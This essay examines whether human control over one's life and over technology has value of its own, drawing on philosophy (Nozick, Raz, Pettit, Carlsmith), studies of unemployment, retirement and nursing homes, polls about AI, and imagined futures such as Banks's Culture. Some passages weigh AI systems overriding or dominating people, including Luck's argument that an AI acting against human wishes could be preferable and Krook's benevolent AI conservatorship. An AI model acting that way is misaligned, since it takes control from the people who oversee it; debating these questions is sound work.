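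*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), by the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz, reports an experiment designed to measure how much people value making a decision themselves, apart from its results. Participants could make a decision about money or leave it to a partner, and they stated the terms on which they would find the two options equally good. The economists then turned each option into a lottery with the same prizes and chances as that option, and asked the same participants what each lottery was worth to them. Participants who cared only about money would have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, they valued the lottery based on leaving the decision to the partner about 17 per cent more, which suggests that they had wanted extra money for giving up control. But people can want things that do them no good, and philosophers have looked for cases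 that test whether a wish like this is reasonable.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. A person connected to it might believe she was writing a great novel while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick thought most people would refuse to connect for life. He suggested that people want to do things as well as feel as if they were doing them. He also suggested that they want to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank is not.

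Nozick was arguing against the view that only experiences make a life good or bad for the person living it. The best-known version is hedonism, which holds that only pleasure is good for its own sake and only pain is bad for its own sake. A hedonist would say that Irena loses nothing to her guardian. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, his argument is most convincing as an inference to the best explanation: most people would rather stay in reality even though the machine offers more pleasure, and the best explanation is that something besides experience matters, though critics have looked for a different one.

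In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked three groups of 24 students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could leave it. In the group told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, 13 per cent wanted to leave. In the group told that they were really rich artists in Monaco, 50 per cent wanted to leave, as did 54 per cent of the group told nothing about their real lives. If people cared about reality above all, more of them should have chosen Monaco. De Brigard thought that many people prefer the life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) also mentions a dislike of risk.

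In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to remove such distractions one at a time. Each student considered only one version of the choice.

| Version of the choice | Share preferring reality |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 84% |
| With fewer distracting details | about 68% |
| On behalf of a stranger | about 56% |
| On behalf of a stranger who has already spent half his time in the machine | about 45% |

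Weijers concluded that the last version gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism. But nearly half the students preferred reality even when the machine offered more pleasure, which is hard to explain if almost everyone cares only about experience.

Another philosopher, Basil Smith, doubted that the students' attachment to a familiar life was a bias, because someone who leaves the machine loses everyone they have ever known, and wanting to keep them is reasonable. A later test, reported in *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019), supports him. Of 140 American adults, 42 per cent thought it would be best for them to enter the machine. In a different group of 101 people, who imagined that their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68 per cent thought so. Weijers had argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias best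 explained why people refuse the machine, but now concluded that relationships matter more to people than reality does.

These experiments mostly concern reality and company, and a person can have both without control; a prisoner, for example, is still in touch with reality. The closest thing to a test of control is a change in wording between two of Weijers's experiments. In the first, the stranger still made his own decisions inside the machine, and 60 per cent of students said he should connect. In the second, he only felt as if he made them, and 55 per cent said he should connect. With groups of 124 and 77 students, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The students may also have missed the change, which affected only a sentence or two of a long story.

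### What hedonists can say about the guardian

Hedonists can ask how the guardian could harm Irena if it changes nothing she ever feels. They can also explain why many people dislike the story. Losing control usually leads to something unpleasant, so people learn to dread it. They may still feel that dread when a story rules out any unpleasant result, just as a visitor on a glass floor high above a street may be frightened even though she knows the floor will hold.

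Some of Nozick's defenders compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one in reality and one in a machine. Most people seem to think the real life is better. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who are sympathetic to hedonism, answer that people may be judging the real life better on moral grounds, because only it benefits others. This answer doesn't apply to Irena, whose bread feeds real customers whether or not she has a guardian.

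A different reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the freebie problem, does apply to Irena. Nobody can be certain that hedonism is true, so even someone who is 99 per cent sure of it should choose a life without a guardian if that life would be just as happy. We therefore learn little from that choice about how much control is worth. We would learn more by asking how many happy years Irena should give up to be rid of the guardian. Many people who would choose the equally happy life without a guardian might not give up a single year for it.

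### Being the author of one's own life

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a life can go better because the person living it has shaped it. To be autonomous in his sense, people need the mental ability to make and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

Raz used two stories to explain what makes options adequate. A man has fallen into a pit from which he can't escape. He has enough food, but his choices are all trivial, such as when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so everything she does has to help keep her alive. Both make choices all day, but Raz thought neither was autonomous.

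If Irena's guardian secretly sends her customers, it takes away some of her autonomy by manipulating her life. If it never acts, she has made her own plans from real options, and she has little to complain about under Raz's conditions for autonomy.

People have also lived well in societies that chose their work and spouses for them. Raz accepted this, and thought autonomy was essential to a good life only in societies like modern ones, where people expect to choose their careers and partners. If institutions changed enough, people might flourish without it again. He also thought autonomy was valuable only when people used it to pursue something good, so a cruel life is no better for being freely chosen.

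His argument is about control over one's own life. A city without elections could offer its residents plenty of good options, and so could software that none of them controlled. But some options depend on institutions. Nobody can choose to become a judge if machines run all the courts, and people with no share in collective decisions can't stop such options from disappearing.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, makes the much stronger claim that no reward could make up for the loss of autonomy. He imagines a benevolent AI that makes better decisions than people do and therefore puts all of humanity under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone who can't manage their own affairs. He compares people under such an AI to the "happy slaves" whom defenders of American slavery described, and quotes Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery and wrote that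 slaves sing most when they are most unhappy.

Douglass's evidence refutes the slaveholders, but it doesn't settle whether happiness could compensate for lost autonomy, because the people he described were not happy. Slavery also involved violence and forced work, which would be terrible even if autonomy had no value of its own. People also give up autonomy for other things. A nun who takes a vow of obedience lets someone else decide much of her life, and she may gain something she values more. However, she chooses the vow and can usually leave, unlike the people in Krook's story.

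### Why a kind master may still be a wrong

In Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* (1879), Torvald adores his wife Nora and lets her do almost anything she likes. But the law and customs of the time give him power over her, so she can do what she likes only as long as he allows it. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit uses the couple in *Just Freedom* (2014) to explain why freedom requires *non-domination*. According to his earlier book *Republicanism* (1997), one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere at will in choices the other is in a position to make. "At will" means that nothing forces them to consider the other person's interests or opinions. Someone can therefore dominate another person without interfering, or even wanting to.

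If Pettit is right, no one who depends on another's permission is free. Someone who lives under an unchecked power depends on its permission, however kindly it behaves. Irena is therefore unfree in both versions of her story, including the one in which the guardian does nothing.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, discusses the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that even a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate people, because they would have no way to overthrow it. They would be like the pets of a kind owner. Luck points out that the same reasoning applies to a perfectly good God, who could also interfere in people's choices and whom nobody could remove from power. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist, but many people who value freedom do not hope for this.

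Luck concludes that people should not want to be as free as possible. He imagines future humans who become corrupt and decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them. A friendly AI that could act against their wishes would stop them, but an obedient one would not. Luck thinks the first AI is better, even though it dominates people. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents need some power to dominate their children in order to give them the care and intimacy they need.

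These examples suggest that domination can be worth accepting, but people may still lose something by it. A patient who loses a leg to save her life is better off, but she has still lost a leg. Luck's conclusion also applies only to a ruler who interferes for the right reasons. He doubts that a superintelligent AI would do so, and if it didn't, people who could not remove it would have no remedy.

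Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who define freedom in terms of what others would prevent a person from doing, explain differently what is wrong with a kind master. Nora can't be sure of keeping her allowance if she contradicts Torvald as often as she likes. A kind master may also turn cruel. If the chance of that is 1 per cent each year, the chance that it happens within thirty years is 26 per cent. On this view, power that the master never uses is bad because he might use it. If he were certain never to use it, whatever Nora did, she would lose nothing.

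Pettit's standard may also be impossible to meet. Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that a large enough group of citizens could always join forces and oppress the rest, so everyone is always subject to somebody's power. Defenders of Pettit can reply that an unorganised crowd can't yet decide anything. But then how easily the crowd could organise matters, which again makes domination partly a question of probability.

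Of all these arguments, Pettit's most clearly supports giving people a share in collective decisions. He argues that a government can interfere in people's lives through law without dominating them if they share control over it and can contest what it does. His argument also applies to humanity as a whole if some machine or small group gains power that nobody can check. It fits passive loss of control less well, because people may be unable to change course even though they have no master.

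### Achievement, and a life of games

People often admire a result because someone achieved it. Nyholm gives the example of the gymnast Simone Biles, whom spectators admire partly for her control over her own body. If a machine had moved her limbs through the same routine, they would have no reason to admire her for it. Achievements therefore seem to require control. If achievements are also valuable for their own sake, as some philosophers think, then the control they contain is valuable too.

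Irena has achieved something if she built up the bakery herself and the guardian never acted. If the guardian sent her customers whenever she was failing, she has achieved less than she believes. Unlike Pettit, someone who values achievement has no reason to object to a guardian that never acts.

Difficulty alone doesn't make an activity worthwhile. John Rawls imagined a man who likes nothing better than counting blades of grass in parks. Counting a million blades would take great effort, but few people would call it a valuable achievement. A hedonist could add that people enjoy succeeding at difficult things, and that success is good because of that pleasure.

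People might also still be able to achieve things after losing much of their control over the world. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Suits imagined a future in which machines meet every need and people have nothing left to do except play games. Even building a house would be a game there, because people could have houses without working for them. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher argues that such a life could be good. He accepts that machines may take over achievements such as scientific discoveries, but thinks people could still develop skills, make friends and achieve things in games.

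Suits was less sure. At the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which people learn that everything they do is a game and decide that their lives are hardly worth living. Real players have reacted differently to superior machines. Chess remains popular decades after a computer beat the world champion. But the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that even if he became number one, there was an entity that no one could defeat.

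Golf and chess players need control over their own moves, but not over the course of technology. Some achievements, though, belong to humanity as a whole. People eradicated smallpox in the 1970s through a campaign involving many countries and many thousands of health workers. If machines planned and carried out every such campaign, patients would benefit just as much, but nobody could take pride in having ended a disease.

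### Control over oneself and over others

Nyholm argues that the value of control depends on who controls whom. Many philosophers have thought self-control is good for its own sake, but most people think it is wrong in itself for one adult to control another completely. Immanuel Kant counted self-control as part of a person's inner worth, but thought it was unconditionally good only in someone with a good will, because it makes a villain more dangerous. Nyholm also cites Martha Nussbaum, who treats control over one's environment as part of a dignified life. This control includes taking part in politics, holding property and being able to work.

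Nyholm then suggests that some control over AI is a form of self-control. When people use an AI system to pursue their own goals, they may be extending their agency into it. He compares someone who loses control of such a system to a drunk driver who loses control of a car. Organisations can also show the virtue of self-control or the vice of lacking it, as when a military unit keeps or loses command of its weapons.

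The comparison works for a writer and her software, but less well for a company whose software affects millions of people. If a social media company keeps firm control of the program that decides what its users see, it shows self-control in Nyholm's sense. But it also gains influence over those users, and controlling its own software doesn't make that influence good in itself.

Losing control of robots that resemble people could be dangerous, but keeping complete control of them would at least symbolise one person's control of another. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours, so he worries mainly about this symbolism. He recommends not building humanlike robots without a strong reason.

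Chin and colleagues mention a reply by Vacek, who argued in 2023 that people should want considerable but limited control over AI, because complete control would defeat the purpose of a machine that is supposed to work things out for itself. Vacek also pointed out that considerable control over other people is often acceptable. A teacher may stop a pupil smoking in class, for example, but may not choose the pupil's friends. This comparison is only partly helpful, because people in such roles can usually enforce the limits on how they are controlled. An employee can quit, but a robot with a mind might not be able to.

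Chin and colleagues define control as reaching one's goals. Part of the dilemma disappears under that definition, because people can reach their goals without directing every machine that helps them.

### Who would be controlling the future

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the novelist and scholar C. S. Lewis argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument. The owner of an aeroplane or a radio station can refuse to let other people use it, and armies can use aeroplanes to bomb people. Each generation also has power over later ones, because it decides what they will inherit. Lewis feared that some future generation would learn to shape its descendants' minds as it pleased. These "conditioners" would have stopped believing in any moral standard above their own wishes, so only their natural impulses would guide them.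 Nature would then control the conditioners, and through them everyone else.

Lewis was right that a technology under human control may still be out of most people's control. But gaining power over nature doesn't always leave someone else worse off. A vaccine gives power to the company that makes it, but it also protects the patient from a disease. Earlier generations also shaped their children's minds, though Lewis thought this was different because they passed on values they felt bound by themselves. That difference may be a reason to limit what any generation does to its descendants, but it doesn't show that the descendants would be better off if nobody influenced them.

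The American philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Lewis in *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024), a series of essays on how tightly people should try to control the future. Many AI safety researchers fear that a powerful AI with slightly wrong values would destroy nearly everything people care about. Carlsmith points out that other people's values also differ slightly from one's own, and nobody knows how those differences would grow if someone had enormous power to pursue their values. A person who took this reasoning far enough might trust only themselves with the future, and everyone else would have the same reason to seize control of it first.

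Carlsmith takes the danger from AI seriously, and recalls Timothy Treadwell, who loved the wild bears he lived among in Alaska until one killed him in 2003. He doesn't conclude that people should give up control, but he thinks those who want to control the future should also respect boundaries, share power with people who have different values, and leave room for things nobody planned. A gardener, for example, can keep out poisonous plants without deciding where every flower will grow.

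Deciding how much room to leave for unplanned change is harder, because people can't know in advance which changes they would later be glad of, and a change that seems harmless may become irreversible. Carlsmith's argument therefore better supports keeping a few protections, such as the power to stop a dangerous machine, than making a detailed plan for later generations. It also counts against assuming that more human control is always better.

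### What one person would lose

A nurse in a country of fifty million people votes, but she has never affected which technologies anyone develops. If humanity could no longer direct technology, she would lose only the tiny influence she has now.

The nurse might still lose a lot of protection if the people who now direct technology lost control of it. An airline passenger can't fly the plane but has good reason to want a pilot who also hopes to land safely. Similarly, the people who direct technology breathe the same air as the nurse and fear many of the same diseases. They may be selfish, but other people can sometimes persuade or replace them. Their control therefore has instrumental value for her, which would disappear only if whatever took their place were certain to treat her at least as well.

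Comparing her with an Indian farmer under British rule helps show whether she would lose anything else. Independence in 1947 gave him very little personal influence, since he was one of about 173 million voters in the first general election a few years later. Yet many people like him thought self-government mattered to them. They had many other reasons to resent British rule, including heavy taxes and the Bengal famine of 1943, so the case can't prove that self-government has final value. But it would be strange to tell the farmer that independence could have mattered to him only if it made him richer or gave him a real chance of deciding an election.

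Pettit can explain why. As a citizen, the farmer had the same standing as anyone else to vote, complain and organise, and no foreign ruler could take it away at will. The nurse would lose this kind of standing if a machine or a small group gained unchecked power over her country. If she already lives under a dictator, she has no such standing to lose, but she might lose the hope that she or her children will have it one day.

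The loss would also depend on what she wants to do with her life. If she wants to care for her patients and bring up her children, she may be able to do both as well as before. But if she spends her evenings campaigning against autonomous weapons, the campaign will be pointless once people can no longer influence which weapons exist. Even if the machines in charge scrapped those weapons, she would have had no part in it. Few people devote themselves to campaigns like hers, and most would probably miss control over their own work and families much more.

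## How people fare when they have little control over their lives

Many people already have little say over how they spend their days, and others no longer need to work. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of several such groups to learn how people might fare if machines took over most jobs. They work at Google DeepMind, an AI company that stands to gain from automation, but they don't play down the harm that losing a job can do.

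How well people seem to fare with little control depends partly on what researchers measure. *Mood* is how people feel from hour to hour, *life satisfaction* is how they rate their life as a whole, and a *sense of purpose* is the feeling that what they do matters. The parent of a newborn may be tired and irritable all day and still feel that life has never had more purpose.

### People who lost their jobs

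In 2010 Andreas Knabe and colleagues reported that unemployed Germans were much less satisfied with their lives than Germans with jobs, although their average mood over a day was about the same. Suppose a woman spends eight of her 16 waking hours at work, which she rates 5 out of 10, and the other eight on leisure, which she rates 7. Her average is 6. If she loses her job, worry may lower her rating of leisure to 6, but she now has 16 hours of it, so her average is still 6. If an interviewer asked about her life as a whole, she would probably think of the job she had lost and rate her life lower than before.

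Unhappy or unhealthy people may be more likely to lose their jobs, which makes it hard to tell what unemployment itself does. Researchers therefore look at factory closures, when everyone loses their job at once. Chan and colleagues cite a Danish study in which workers' risk of death was 79 per cent higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11 per cent higher twenty years later. A 79 per cent increase would raise deaths in that first year from, say, two in 1,000 workers to about 3.6. The risk rose despite Denmark's generous benefits. In another study, closures increased depression almost four times as much in the United States as in Europe.

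The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that unemployed people suffer mainly from losing the daily structure, social contact, status, regular activity and shared purpose that work provides. David Fryer thought the lack of money did more damage because it keeps people from planning their future, so in his view they suffer largely from a loss of control. When two researchers compared the theories among unemployed Australians, financial strain predicted distress best, but status, daily structure and shared purpose also mattered.

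Other people's expectations matter too. Unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and were no longer expected to have a job, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. They may also have gained a little control, because the job centre could no longer make them apply for work. British people minded unemployment less if their partner or many people in their region were also out of work. Today's unemployed may therefore be unhappier than people would be in a society where hardly anyone had a job. But if machines replaced only some workers, those workers would probably feel much as the unemployed do now.

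### People who could choose

Retired people don't have jobs either, but more than 90 per cent of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. In a study that followed people through retirement, about 70 per cent felt much the same afterwards, 25 per cent felt worse for a while and then recovered, and 5 per cent felt better. The study included only people who lived for about eight more years, so it may have missed some who fared badly.

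Chan and colleagues think retirees do better than unemployed people largely because most of them chose to stop working. Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees say they were forced to stop, for example by illness, redundancy or a relative who needed care. They report worse physical and mental health than those who chose to retire, even when researchers allow for differences in health and income. But surveys measure health imperfectly, and someone who is miserable in retirement may be more likely to remember it as forced.

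A study of mothers had a similar result. Those who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worst, even compared with those who worked because they needed the money and would have preferred to be at home.

On average, however, retirees have a slightly weaker sense of purpose than people who work, although it often grows stronger in people who leave exhausting jobs with little autonomy. Early retirement also appears to speed up the decline of memory and other mental abilities. Volunteering may help with both, and some studies find benefits from as little as an hour a week. But people who already feel well and have a purpose in life are also more likely to volunteer.

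Lottery winners have even more choice than retirees. In several American and Swedish studies, between 85 and 89 per cent of winners kept working. Few winners in the Swedish study could have afforded to stop, because the average prize was just under $400,000, which would provide about $12,000 a year if the winner spent 3 per cent of it annually. But in one American study the average was $7.2 million, or $216,000 a year at the same rate, and most winners kept working. Many of the Swedish winners took unpaid leave or cut their hours.

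In 2020 Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini reported that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, though the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. The winners had also gained control over their lives, because they could keep their jobs or leave them, so we can learn little from them about how people would feel if they were equally rich but depended on someone else's permission.

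### People who live on someone else's money

Citizens of the Gulf states come closer to that position. In 2001 most of these states employed more than 60 per cent of their working citizens, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90 per cent. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that public employees in Arab countries are happier than people who work for private firms, but public employees also have better pay, more security and lighter workloads, which could explain the whole difference. After oil prices fell in 2014, several Gulf governments cut subsidies and often repressed protests. A researcher who interviewed citizens a few years earlier might have found them very satisfied without noticing how little they could do if their governments became less generous.

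The same weakness can go unnoticed in a marriage. Women with their own income are more likely to leave unhappy marriages, but no more likely to leave happy ones. When an American couple divorces after the age of 50, the woman's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and the man's by 21 per cent. A wife without an income may be as happy as anyone while her marriage is good, so a survey of contented couples would miss most of the harm of depending on a husband.

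### Giving nursing-home residents more control

In most of these studies, people with more control also differ in other ways, such as wealth or health. An experiment can avoid this problem by giving some people more control and comparing them with others who don't get it.

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested the effects of giving residents of a Connecticut nursing home more control over their lives (*The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, 1976). The home's administrator told the residents of one floor that they were responsible for themselves, let them make some choices, and gave each of them a plant to look after. The administrator told the residents of another floor that the staff were responsible for them, and nurses watered their plants. Three weeks later, the residents with more responsibility were more alert and active and felt better.

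A similar experiment in Ohio used bird feeders. The table gives residents' average ratings of their own happiness in the two experiments, which used different scales. The ratings come from the World Database of Happiness entries *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* and *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*.

| What the administrator told residents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Connecticut:** you are responsible for yourselves | 6.31 | 6.65 |
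| **Connecticut:** the staff are responsible for you | 5.99 | 5.84 |
| **Ohio:** make your own decisions, and look after a feeder | 4.07 | 5.42 |
| **Ohio:** your happiness is our responsibility | 3.61 | 3.69 |
| **Ohio:** nothing | 3.83 | 3.67 |

The Ohio result looks stronger, but the staff's ratings cast doubt on it. Staff rated the residents with feeders as happier than before, up from 5.86 to 7.43, but their ratings of residents who had heard no message rose slightly more, from 4.50 to 6.25. People who have just heard a speech about taking responsibility may also feel obliged to report an improvement.

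The Connecticut experiment owes much of its fame to what happened later. After eighteen months, 7 of the 47 residents with more responsibility had died, compared with 13 of the 44 others. Rodin and Langer at first calculated that if the treatment had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 600 experiments. They had made a mistake. Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, quotes their correction, which reduced a measure called the z-score from 3.14 to 1.73. The odds then become about one in twelve, and the researchers themselves asked for "a more cautious interpretation". But few people noticed. The psychologist James Coyne found 848 citations of the study and only six of the correction, according to McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*

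Hall goes too far in concluding that the treatment had no effect on deaths. An experiment with 91 people could easily have failed to detect an effect even if the treatment had halved the death rate. But Hall is right that the method was weak. The researchers assigned whole floors to the treatments, so kinder nurses on one floor could explain the result, and even the one-in-twelve figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

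In a 1976 experiment by Richard Schulz, students visited people in a retirement home. Some residents decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted. Others had no say but knew in advance when a visitor would come. These two groups did about equally well, and better than residents who received surprise visits or none, so people may sometimes benefit more from knowing what will happen than from deciding it. After the experiment ended, those two groups declined while the others stayed about the same, so giving people something to look forward to and then withdrawing it may be worse than never offering it.

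Later research suggests a modest link between control and how residents feel. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* combined eight studies and found that residents who felt more controlled by others had lower psychological wellbeing. The correlation was −0.28, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. This accounts for about 8 per cent of the differences in psychological wellbeing between residents. The correlation with physical wellbeing was practically zero. Depression may also make people feel more controlled, so the psychological link may not be an effect of control.

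### Control at work and heart disease

The Whitehall II study has followed British civil servants for decades. It recruited 10,308 of them, aged 35 to 55, between 1985 and 1988, according to *Social inequalities in multimorbidity, frailty, disability, and transitions to mortality*. In 1997 Michael Marmot and colleagues reported that those with little control over their work were more likely to develop heart disease. The researchers thought low control helped explain why junior staff had more heart disease than senior staff, even though nearly all had secure office jobs.

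Critics suspected that low control was only a sign of other disadvantages. Suppose 3 per cent of poor workers and 1 per cent of rich ones develop heart disease, regardless of how much control they have. If 80 per cent of workers with little control are poor, compared with 20 per cent of workers with a lot, heart disease will develop in 2.6 per cent of the first group and 1.4 per cent of the second. Low control would appear to almost double the risk even though it had no effect.

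Most later studies examined *job strain* (high demands combined with little control). *Work Stress as a Risk Factor for Cardiovascular Disease* (Kivimäki and Kawachi, 2015) describes an analysis of almost 200,000 European workers. Workers with job strain had a 43 per cent higher risk of heart disease in the published studies but only a 16 per cent higher risk in the unpublished data, apparently because striking results were more likely to be published. The combined figure was 23 per cent, and it hardly changed when the researchers allowed for social position and lifestyle. Kivimäki and Kawachi therefore doubt that these factors explain the link, but they knew of no large randomised trial that could settle the question.

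In *Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease* (2020), Rugulies, Framke and colleagues studied nearly all Danish employees aged 30 to 59, about 1.66 million people. They estimated job strain mainly from each person's occupation, because people with undiagnosed heart disease may report strain in a survey whatever their job. Workers in strained jobs had a 16 per cent higher risk of coronary heart disease, or 10 per cent higher after the researchers adjusted for household income. That is one to two extra cases a year per 10,000 workers.

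The Danish results give mixed evidence that job strain causes heart disease. People who moved into strained jobs had a 20 per cent higher risk than people who stayed out of them, but so did people who had just left strained jobs. Some of those who left may already have been falling ill. Five years of strain also seemed no worse than one or two. Rugulies and colleagues note that it is hard to know how much to correct for social position. Education and occupation partly determine who gets a job with little control, so correcting for them may hide a real effect and ignoring them may exaggerate it.

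Even if job strain causes heart disease, the harm may come from the combination of high demands and little control. A waiter serving eight tables of impatient customers has both. If machines met people's needs, people would have little control but few demands, and we can't learn from studies of job strain how that would affect the heart.

### What people say they would accept

Many people expect life without work to be worse than most retirees find it. In a December 2025 American poll cited by Chan and colleagues, 67 per cent said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

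Americans are also reluctant to let AI make some important decisions. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 adults, and 71 per cent opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions, while 7 per cent were in favour. Sixty per cent said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. In June 2025 Pew asked 5,023 adults about a wider range of tasks. About 70 per cent accepted at least a small role for AI in looking for fraud in benefit claims, which is close to what Robodebt was supposed to do. But 73 per cent thought AI should have no role in advising people about their faith in God.

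Some people would let AI govern them. A 2021 survey by IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. Fifty-one per cent of Europeans liked the idea, as did 75 per cent of people in China, but 69 per cent of British respondents were against it. Some of those in favour may have mainly wanted fewer politicians.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Sixty-four per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable.

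These answers don't show how much people value control for its own sake. Someone may oppose automated hiring because she expects the software to make mistakes, and change her mind if it turns out to be fairer than a manager. To find out whether she would still object, a pollster would have to describe a future in which machines decide well and nobody can remove them. Few people could picture such a future clearly enough to predict how they would feel in it.

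### Losing control alone and losing it together

The people in these studies live among others who still have control. A nursing-home resident may have a daughter who complains to the manager, and inspectors can close the home. A wife without an income can ask a court for a divorce and a share of the property. If everybody lost control, nobody would be left to help, so dependence may look safer in these studies than it would be. It may also look more humiliating than it would be, because a resident who can't choose her own bedtime knows that other people still choose theirs.

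Almost all of these people also lost control over their own lives, whereas most people have never had much personal influence over technology or government. A Swiss study bears more directly on collective control. In 2000 Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer reported that, among more than 6,000 residents, people were happier in cantons where citizens had more power to decide matters by referendum. The difference was smaller for foreigners, who lived under the same laws but couldn't vote. This suggests that people may enjoy having a say as well as getting better policies. But in 2008 David Dorn and colleagues found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction in newer data.

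### When people get used to having less

People often adapt to a loss, so it is hard to tell from their satisfaction how much they have lost. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. Sen doubted that the widows were healthier. He thought they had learned to expect so little that they didn't think their poor health worth mentioning.

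People can also genuinely adapt. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues asked 49 patients with kidney failure and 49 healthy people about their mood several times a day for a week. The patients spent hours each week attached to a dialysis machine, but their average mood was about the same as the healthy people's. Yet in other studies, many dialysis patients have said they would give up a substantial part of their remaining lives to be healthy. Patients can feel fine from day to day and still think they have lost something important.

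People who lost control of a technology or a government might likewise be cheerful most of the time and still be willing to give up a lot to get that control back. A researcher could learn this by asking what they would trade for it, as well as how they feel. But while dialysis patients can usually remember having healthy kidneys, people born after the loss would have no memory of having control, so their answers would be weaker evidence of what it was worth.

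## What futures with less human control could be like, and whether lives in them would be worth living

Machines may one day run most of what people now run themselves, including courts, hospitals and armies. Asking whether life would still be worth living could mean asking whether it would be good enough for the people living it, whether it would be better than life today, or whether humanity had given up a much better future.

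Suppose a man sells an old painting for £20,000 and pays off his debts. Years later, he learns that it was a Rembrandt worth £20 million. His life is good, and better than before the sale, but he gave up nearly everything the painting could have brought him. Humanity would be in a similar position if machines looked after people well on Earth but kept the rest of the solar system for their own purposes. Lives can also be worse than today's and still be worth living. Life expectancy in England in 1900 was about 47, and most people were presumably glad to be alive.

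The five futures below are illustrations, not forecasts. To make them easier to compare, each includes a day in the life of the same woman, Leila, who lives in a seaside town.

### Delegation that people can still undo

In the first future, software schedules the buses, treats routine illnesses and teaches most lessons. Leila works two days a week with pupils who learn better from a person. Today she sits on a panel of twelve residents, drawn by lot, that reviews the software allocating hospital beds. The panel finds that the software has been sending elderly patients home too early and votes to suspend it. By the afternoon, nurses who practise allocating beds every month have taken over. For a few weeks, while engineers correct the fault, patients wait twice as long.

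Leila and her neighbours can change this arrangement, so they have delegated a great deal without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that delegation doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment if people keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the machines, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Keeping control has drawbacks for the town. Nurses have to spend time practising, service slows whenever the town suspends the software, and a panel may suspend software that was working well.

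### Comfort under the Culture's machines

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks set a series of novels, beginning in 1987, in the Culture, a society that machines rule kindly and dependably. In *A few notes on The Culture*, he describes about thirty trillion people scattered across the galaxy, mostly on Orbitals, which are enormous ring-shaped artificial habitats. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run the starships and many of the Orbitals. The Culture has no money or laws. People live for about four centuries, can switch off pain, and have glands that release mood-changing drugs on demand, without side effects.

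On an Orbital, Leila might share a house with several generations of loosely related people. She might practise the piano in the morning, then travel a thousand kilometres for lunch with friends. In the evening she might vote on whether to turn a valley into a lake, and the Orbital's Mind would carry out the decision. If she murdered someone, a machine would follow her for the rest of her life to make sure she never did it again.

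Like any citizen, Leila can call a vote on any issue, and every human or machine with a reasonable claim to be affected can take part. But machines usually carry out the results, with humans acting mainly as go-betweens. On starships, people have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and Banks remarks that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen to them. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* notes that citizens can tell the Minds to stop monitoring their conversations, and that the Minds appear to obey. Leila could do very little if a Mind refused.

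Leila could at least leave, as long as some machine was willing to take her. Before the Culture went to war with another civilisation, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral, and many of its members never rejoined.

Banks thought people in the Culture would have everything except a way to feel useful. The Culture therefore has an organisation called Contact, which tries to help less advanced civilisations, but it is small, so most citizens can feel useful only indirectly, through its work. In a 2010 interview that Roberts (2014) published, Banks said people in the Culture make art because they enjoy it, not to prove how brilliant they are, since they know almost any Mind could do it better.

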